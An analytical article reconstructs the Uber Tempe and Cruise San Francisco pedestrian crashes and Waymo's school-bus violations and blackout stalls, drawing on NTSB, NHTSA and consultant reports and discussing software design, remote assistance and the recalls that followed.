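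## Two crashes reconstructed from logs: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Companies seldom release records of what a car's sensors detected and how its driving software used the data, but investigators have published detailed reconstructions of two crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Investigators found no broken component that explained either car's behaviour. Both software versions are long out of service.

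### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A Volvo SUV hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, at 39 mph (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue at about ten at night, where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo with an experimental ADS. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US accident investigator, gives the sequence below. "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

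| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path | Radar estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | No tracking history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | No tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | New history available |
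| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between standing still and the left lane | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | New history available |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Car planned to steer round her to the right |
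| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | Delay ended; alert sounded and car planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Safety driver turned the wheel, which switched off the ADS |

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car therefore detected her early enough to track her, but it failed to predict where she was going.

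The software based its predictions on a goal and a tracking history. The goal was the typical aim of that class of object, so the software expected a vehicle in a lane to follow the lane. The tracking history was the list of positions where the sensors had already detected the object. Velocity is the change in position over time,

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

so calculating it from positions takes at least two of them. Uber's software stopped using the history whenever an object's classification changed. With a single position left, it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When the classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software applied the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. She was in fact walking across the lanes, which neither prediction allowed for.

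A steadier classifier would have helped. Keeping the object's past positions would also have helped, because a line of positions across a road shows movement whether the object is labelled "bicycle" or "other".

The NTSB also says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same report, according to which the software could classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian and, if that classification stayed the same, might predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity. On either account, the design dealt poorly with people who crossed between junctions.

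The car was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, so none of the deceleration shown in the table before the last fifth of a second was a response to Herzberg.

### The built-in delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the safety driver took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and used it because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The safety driver got no warning when the delay began.

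After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The limits were as important as the delay. If braking can increase by only 5 m/s³, the car needs 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and Herzberg was 1.2 seconds away when the software recognised the emergency. Starting to brake at once, at the permitted rate, would have reduced the speed by about

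½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s,

or 8 mph. Starting after the delay, with 0.2 seconds left, would have reduced it by 0.1 m/s.

The collision was unavoidable only within these limits. The police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. Herzberg was about 22 metres away, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The stopping distance ignores the time brakes take to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

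The system therefore behaved mostly as designed. It was following explicit rules when it discarded the history, assumed that unknown objects would stay still, imposed the delay and withheld hard braking. The changing classification was a performance weakness that no rule required. In ISO 21448's terms, these were functional insufficiencies, and the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across a dark road.

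### The safety driver

The design relied on the safety driver in an emergency. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The phone's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

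The driver told investigators she had been using the test system's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet recorded no interaction at that time. In a test at the site under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers among the contributing factors.

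Uber had removed two other protections. In autumn 2017 it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

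### Tempe a minute earlier

A diagnostic check at 9:57 p.m. would almost certainly have found no fault. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the safety driver had inspected the car before setting off. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. NTSB investigators also found that the ADS's record of the car's motion matched separate data from Volvo's control units. A check of the factory emergency braking would have shown that it was switched off, as specified.

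Someone who knew the software's rules could have predicted that the car would not brake hard if a person crossed away from a crosswalk, the classification kept changing, and the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. But they could not have predicted from the rules that the software would keep changing its classification of Herzberg. That depended on how she and the bicycle appeared to the sensors that night, and finding it out required testing. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Those trips could be used to estimate how rarely such crashes happened there, but not to predict what the car would do when somebody walked a bicycle across the road.

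### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The robotaxi in San Francisco had nobody inside. After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and had limited time, but several of its findings are unflattering to the company.

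The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk across the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic in her way. The Nissan's driver, who fled afterwards, hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. The car carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

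Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived. That prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software then predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, not whether the two might hit each other.

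Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the robotaxi was tracking her only intermittently. It detected occupied space ahead and so started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, at about the moment she landed in the lane. Koopman uses this calculation to argue that the car had time to stop. But Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, more than two seconds earlier, which is difficult to reconcile with its calculation. Its estimate for a human driver is more convincing. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a person in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit her too.

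### Why the robotaxi pulled over

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact, with the woman underneath it. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after first contact.

Cruise had a written protocol for what its cars should do after a collision. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition, the safer end state that a fallback aims for. In others it was supposed to stay where it was.

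Exponent traces the decision to pull over through these steps:

1. The system correctly detected a collision.
2. To work out where on the car it had happened, the system looked up the tracked position of the object just before impact.
3. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could see only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The track put her at the side of the car.
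4. The system recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. Its rules for a side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
5. The car was already in the outermost lane. But somebody had mislabelled the edge of that lane in the car's map, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and says that correcting either would probably have kept the car where it was. The important error was in the software's estimate of the woman's position. Unstable classification mattered much less than in Tempe, because after a collision the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a person.

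Contractors in Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes, one of them said that the car was already pulling over. They could not have caused a movement that started before they connected, and a search for a human override would have found none.

### The wheel-speed discrepancy

The robotaxi stopped because of its wheels and never recognised that a person was underneath it. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

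When a car moves slowly in a straight line, its wheels turn by nearly the same amount, so a growing difference between them suggests that something is wrong. About 3.8 seconds after first contact, the woman's body resisted the car's motion enough to trigger the traction control. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from the others' to put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, which made it stop.

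Cruise defined a degraded state as one or more "latched failures", meaning failures that stay recorded after detection. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and Koopman attributes the wheel slip to the woman's legs. The system therefore appears to have misclassified an effect of the crash as a component fault, although it correctly detected that the car could no longer drive normally. A technician who saw only the recorded failure might have started by examining the wheel or its sensor.

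The mistake was lucky because, as Koopman notes, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). He also disputes Exponent's description of the final stop as immediate, because Cruise's own definitions suggest that this state slowed the car gradually. The timing supports him, since the car took 3 seconds to stop from no more than 7.7 mph, an average deceleration of at most about 1.2 m/s².

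### San Francisco a minute earlier

A minute before the crash, the robotaxi was not in a degraded state. That morning it had flagged its right front camera for recalibration, and technicians had cleaned the sensors and completed the calibration tests before noon. Most of the 19 work orders in its history were for bringing the car into service, and Exponent found nothing in them that contributed to the crash.

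The map error was presumably there already. A hash comparison would not have caught it, since the car would have been carrying exactly the map that Cruise had issued. Somebody would have had to compare the map with the street to find the error, and ordinary diagnostics did not check for errors of that kind.

Someone who knew the car's rules could have predicted the pull-over if they also knew that the system would label the collision a side impact and that its map ruled out stopping where it was. But the system produced that label only at the moment of contact, from a track that depended on how the woman had landed. Before the crash, an engineer could have made a more general prediction from the design, without foreseeing the Nissan's involvement. Because the lidar sees poorly close to the bumper and the system relies on tracking to choose its response, the car might move when it should stay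 still.

### Were these ordinary engineering defects?

Koopman argues that the San Francisco crash exposed significant technical shortcomings, and that blaming the hit-and-run driver leaves out much of what could be learned from it. A robotaxi will sooner or later encounter collisions that other people cause, and he thinks it needs a sensible response to nearly all of them. He considers a person beneath the car an obvious enough hazard that an analysis of what can happen after a collision should include it. He recommends that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the car should not move again until a remote operator has at least authorised it. Exponent nearly concedes this when it writes that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

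Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track the woman through such an event, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". That is fair for the exact sequence, with the Nissan, the roof and the raised leg. But the only condition that mattered for the pull-over rule was a person low on the ground in front of the car, which can happen in many ways.

The evidence that the crash was foreseeable is stronger for Tempe, because much of it dates from before the crash. Uber trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies and taught them to expect jaywalkers. Several drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber also knew that its safety drivers were unreliable as a backup. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who broke its rule against using phones, and it dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found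 that the company had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it had anticipated.

The main objection to the "ordinary defect" view is that engineers can find a hazard without knowing how to fix it safely. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because a car that brakes violently for a false alarm can itself cause a crash. After Tempe it removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase (from 5 to 20 m/s³), and allowed the software to brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so it is unclear whether the same settings would have worked at the higher speed.

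Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history after a reclassification and to treat crossing the road between junctions as a possible goal. It then simulated the Tempe crash with the software of September 2018, and the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes. The result is good evidence that the changes dealt with that scenario, but it doesn't show much about how the car would respond to other unfamiliar objects.

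The counter-view is persuasive that these kinds of event were foreseeable. Better hazard analysis should have identified both a jaywalker whom the software keeps reclassifying and a person trapped under a car programmed to clear the lane. It would not have predicted the date, the street or the sequence of labels, and a company would still have had to decide how much unnecessary braking or blocked traffic to accept to reduce these risks.

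### What became of the two programmes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks.

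Cruise's troubles came largely from what it told people. The full video of the crash was available at 2:14 a.m., but the company's system did not notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the car's data. An engineer worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise tried to play the full video at those meetings, but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three of them, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead.

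On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the collision software records that Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension. In November, Cruise filed a software recall to address how its cars moved after a collision, and NHTSA listed the recall as covering up to 950 units. NHTSA had separately been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

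Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

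## School buses in Austin: a software update, then a human answer

The Tempe and San Francisco investigations each concerned one car on one night, but in Austin, Texas, the problem affected a fleet. From the autumn of 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and their stop arms (folding stop signs on the side of the bus) out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. Waymo traced a first group of incidents to a software update. In a later incident, the car stopped correctly but then drove on because a person in Michigan gave it a wrong answer.

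### How the update caused the behaviour

Waymo's explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The recall covers Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system, from the software release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. The problem involved two parts of the driving stack.

The older part was a group of features that stop the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On most streets this is appropriate, since a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. The newer part came with the August release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

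Together they produced this sequence:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The software predicted what the bus and the other vehicles nearby were about to do.
3. From those predictions, it determined that the car might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The older features then called for the car to get out of the way.
5. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

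The features in step 4 were in the cars before August, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The earlier prediction method presumably, then, rarely led to step 3 at a school bus. Waymo has not disclosed what the new method got wrong, for instance whether it predicted that the bus was about to pull away.

In ISO 21448's terms, this looks like an insufficiency of specification. The software had grounds for both staying and moving, and nothing gave staying priority. Waymo's remedy supports this reading, because in the new software, remaining stationary for a school bus with active signals takes precedence over clearing the way. The filing mentions other improvements around school buses, but not a withdrawal of the new prediction method. If the software still sometimes wrongly concludes that the car is in the way, the new ranking should make the mistake harmless, provided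 the car recognises the school bus and its active signals.

A diagnostic check would have found nothing. Every car had the release Waymo signed and issued, so version numbers and hashes would have matched. Waymo states that the sensors remained fully functional while the cars drove past the buses. On the recall form, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the vehicles had the defect.

Engineers could have found this problem before the release by testing the rule the cars broke. The rule is short, and a developer can test it directly by running each new release up to a simulated school bus and checking that the car waits until the arm folds away. Checking every interaction between features would be much harder. A system with 200 features (a round number for illustration) has 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs that might interfere with each other, and about 1.3 million sets of three.

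The failure was probably rare. In a statement carried by CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country. The company links 12 citations over about seven weeks to the behaviour. Even at 2,000 encounters a week, that is fewer than one citation per thousand encounters, although citations miss every pass that no camera or police officer recorded. Waymo could easily have simulated a few dozen stops without seeing a failure. Its filing does not describe the tests the company ran before the August release, so it is hard to tell whether Waymo omitted an obvious test or ran one that was too small.

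### From the first known event to the recall

Waymo's filing gives these dates, all in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such passes identify the behaviour and write a software change |
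| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the change as a hotfix, ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo found the 22 September event, which did not lead to a citation, through its own monitoring and only later recognised it as the first of its kind. An increase in the rate at which cars were passing buses exposed the problem, and engineers then worked back to the mechanism. Once they had found it, in October, they could predict that cars with the old software would sometimes move off too early.

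The recall came after the update, as is common when a company can update its software remotely. Waymo owned every affected car and had already updated them all, so it had no other owners to notify. The rollout took 13 days, compared with two years for the Jeep recall, but during that time some cars ran the new software while others still ran the old.

NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the robotaxi came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It turned slightly right to clear the corner of the bus, then swung left across its front, close to students who were getting off, and drove the length of its left side past the extended stop arm. This happened on 22 September, the same date as Waymo's first known event, but neither document connects the two.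 The descriptions also differ, since the car in Waymo's event slowed to 5 mph and the one NHTSA describes initially stopped.

Waymo's account of the Atlanta incident suggests another weakness. According to Reuters, as quoted by The Autopian, the company said the robotaxi had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If that is right, the car lacked the information that should have made it wait, and changing the ranking of two rules would not fix that.

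Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA also considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred. This inference was correct and required no knowledge of the software.

On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Some resemble a diagnostic check, such as whether any system was in a degraded state and whether the car had left its operational design domain. NHTSA also requested the software version in each incident, video combined with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and an explanation of the decision behind each pass. The cause of the behaviour in the recall would show up in those predictions and plans. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

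### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

Three weeks before Waymo filed the recall, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had counted more incidents than the filing would list. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 illegal passes since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a robotaxi and was still in the road when it drove past the bus.

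The numbers 12 and 19 do not contradict each other, because they count different things.

| | Waymo's 12 | The district's 19 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Citations | Illegal passes the district knew of |
| Cause | Only the behaviour in the recall | Any |
| Period | 25 September to 14 November | Start of the school year in August to 20 November |
| Place | No limit stated | Austin ISD buses |

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have BusPatrol cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that the cameras send in footage of possible violations, BusPatrol's staff discard clips that do not appear to show an offence, and the district's police review the rest. If the police agree that a clip shows an offence, they mail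 a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo then had to decide which citations resulted from the defect it was reporting.

We therefore cannot conclude that seven passes (19 minus 12) had some other cause. A few probably did, particularly any that happened before the August release had spread through the fleet in mid-September. Some violations in Atlanta may also have had another cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine there since May 2025, a period that starts more than three months before the release. If some of the nine took place in May, the new prediction method cannot have caused them.

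In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, asks whether the cars had been passing school buses all along or had started to do so that autumn. If the problem was old, Waymo had either missed it or left it alone. If it was new, the company's long record of safe driving came from different software and had not shown how the new release would behave at a school bus. Waymo says in its filing that the behaviour in the recall was new, so the second alternative seems to hold for that behaviour at least. That weakens the case for treating past mileage as evidence about the next update.

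Five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district to say that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the hotfix, because its installation went on until 17 November and the district's letter does not give the software version in each car. The later passes are stronger evidence. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports a 20th incident by 5 December, and FOX 7 Austin lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. On 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, a robotaxi slowed without fully stopping as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

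The district had tried to help in early December. Its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that he lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two robotaxis, and that two or three more violations followed. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests its engineers were worried about whether the cars recognised a bus's signals as well as how the software ranked its rules.

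Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update. The district's count is consistent with that but does not establish it. The count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period that included roughly five weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the expected rise was seven or eight. Even with no improvement, there would be about a one-in-four chance of a rise of five or fewer.

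Whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses is a separate dispute. Peña said they were better, while Koopman's rough calculation was that they were perhaps ten times worse. The district's police had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.34 per cent of that, if both counts cover the same period. The robotaxis therefore did no worse than average if they made up at least 0.34 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and about ten times worse if they made up 0.034 per cent. Neither side has published that share. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98 per cent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with them is a little unfair, since a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver, but Waymo's cars share their software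 and kept committing the same offence.

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had complied (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could instead have, for example, put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route around the buses. By then, further passes were foreseeable. Waymo and the district had a weekly rate to work with, and they disagreed about whether it was low enough for the cars to keep driving.

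### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

The best-documented pass happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which investigators may still revise.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo Jaguar heading east was the first vehicle to stop.

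Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Jaguar sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance. Another car went by in the eastbound lane to the Jaguar's right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Jaguar set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

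The recalled defect may have had no part in this. The Jaguar stopped and stayed stopped until the answer arrived. If the hotfix gave staying stopped priority at a school bus with active signals, the "No" removed the condition for that priority, so the car could have driven on even with the hotfix working perfectly.

The NTSB has not said why the worker gave that answer, or what the worker could see. The wording of the question may have made a mistake easier, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, and a "No" could answer either. The video might also have been poor or delayed, and the worker might have seen four cars drive past the bus and inferred that its signals were off. These are guesses, which the investigators can test against the recordings.

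The outcome was easy to predict from the answer. A car that asks whether a bus has active signals and receives a "No" will drive on. Predicting the answer itself meant predicting how one person would read one scene, and no examination of the car could have done that. A company can still estimate how often such mistakes occur. Suppose its cars meet 5,000 stopped school buses a week, ask about one in 50 of them, and get a wrong "No" to one question in 100. That comes to

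5,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1

wrongly released car a week. The figures are invented, but a company that records its cars' questions and later checks the answers against the video could measure the real ones.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The worker in Novi advised the Jaguar but did not drive it remotely, which would have meant steering, braking or accelerating it in real time.

Remote driving and remote assistance can go wrong in different ways. A remote driver needs a continuous video link with very little delay. At 35 mph a car travels almost 16 metres in a second, so a driver with a one-second lag is reacting to where the car was 16 metres earlier. A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer while the car waits, and the ADS still chooses the path and speed and brakes if somebody steps out. Remote assistants can also give the car instructions. After a Waymo car hit a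 child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports.

The "No" was not a fault because, as far as the preliminary report shows, the link carried the question and the answer, and the car acted on the answer. It was not a compromise, because the worker was authorised and used the proper channel. It was hardly an override either, since the worker only supplied information the car had requested, and a record of overrides might not include it.

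In its December letter, NHTSA had already asked for evidence that could help explain such an answer, including all video of any remote assistance in each incident. It also defined the system under investigation to include software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle". That boundary is sensible, because an engineer who examined only the Jaguar would find that it had sent a reasonable query and followed the answer.

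Waymo could make one wrong answer from a remote worker less dangerous. The software could keep the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker says, or it could ask a second worker when the first answer conflicts with the sensor data. It could also split the question in two. The first two measures would make some cars wait longer, sometimes for a bus whose signals really were off. NHTSA has asked Waymo which criteria the ADS and the remote workers use to decide that a car may proceed past a stopped school bus.

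### The San Francisco blackout

Three weeks before the East Oltorf incident, during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other traffic when the answers came too slowly. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute this to confusion over the lack of working traffic lights.

Waymo gave a more specific explanation in a blog post a few days later. The company said that its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion.

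The arithmetic of queues makes this plausible. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening, with ten requests a minute, almost nobody waits. If the power fails and 60 requests a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait

300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes.

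These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is real. A company can staff for average demand only if its cars mostly need help at different times, and a power failure makes hundreds of them need the same help at once.

Demand for confirmation therefore plausibly caused some of the cars to stall. It is unclear how many, because the explanation comes from Waymo, which claims only that the delays contributed. Other cars may have stopped because junctions were blocked or because their software could not work out the scene. An investigator could separate these causes by comparing the times at which each car sent its request, received an answer and moved.

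Diagnostics on a waiting car would probably have been clean, because a program waiting for a reply is still running and can keep sending heartbeats. The stall was also more predictable than the wrong answer in Austin. Anyone who knew how many workers were on duty and how often cars sent requests about dark signals could have calculated in advance roughly how large a blackout would overwhelm the workers. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That shortens the queue because cars send fewer requests, and it means relying more on the software's judgement.

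### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the remedy in recall 25E084 was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA also wants to identify the causes of the later reports. It closed its October 2025 investigation in favour of the new query.

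The majority is hard to interpret without the totals, which are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's filing lists eight traffic citations from Austin and marks the manufacturer's figures and the overall total as confidential. This account comes from a small website and should be read with some caution.

The first period also lasted only eight weeks, from the first known event to the end of the rollout on 17 November 2025, while the second lasted almost 51, until the query opened, although school was out for some of them. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second (again, invented figures), most would have followed the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.6. Even so, Waymo had presented the update as the remedy for a safety defect, and a remedy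 that left incidents happening at about a quarter of the earlier rate would still be a poor one.

A count of school-bus passes alone cannot show whether the hotfix corrected the behaviour it was written for. The East Oltorf pass happened after the remedy date, but its immediate cause was a human answer. A pass by a car that failed to detect the bus's lights would have a third cause. All of these passes look alike to a bystander, so NHTSA will have to sort them by cause before it can say what failed. The recall query is a step in that work and is not a finding against Waymo.

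The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the recall covered 3,067. NHTSA has not publicly explained the difference. Waymo may have retired some of the recalled cars in the eleven months between the two, but this is a guess. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, which would put its fleet at around 3,900. The smaller number therefore does not mean that the fleet shrank.

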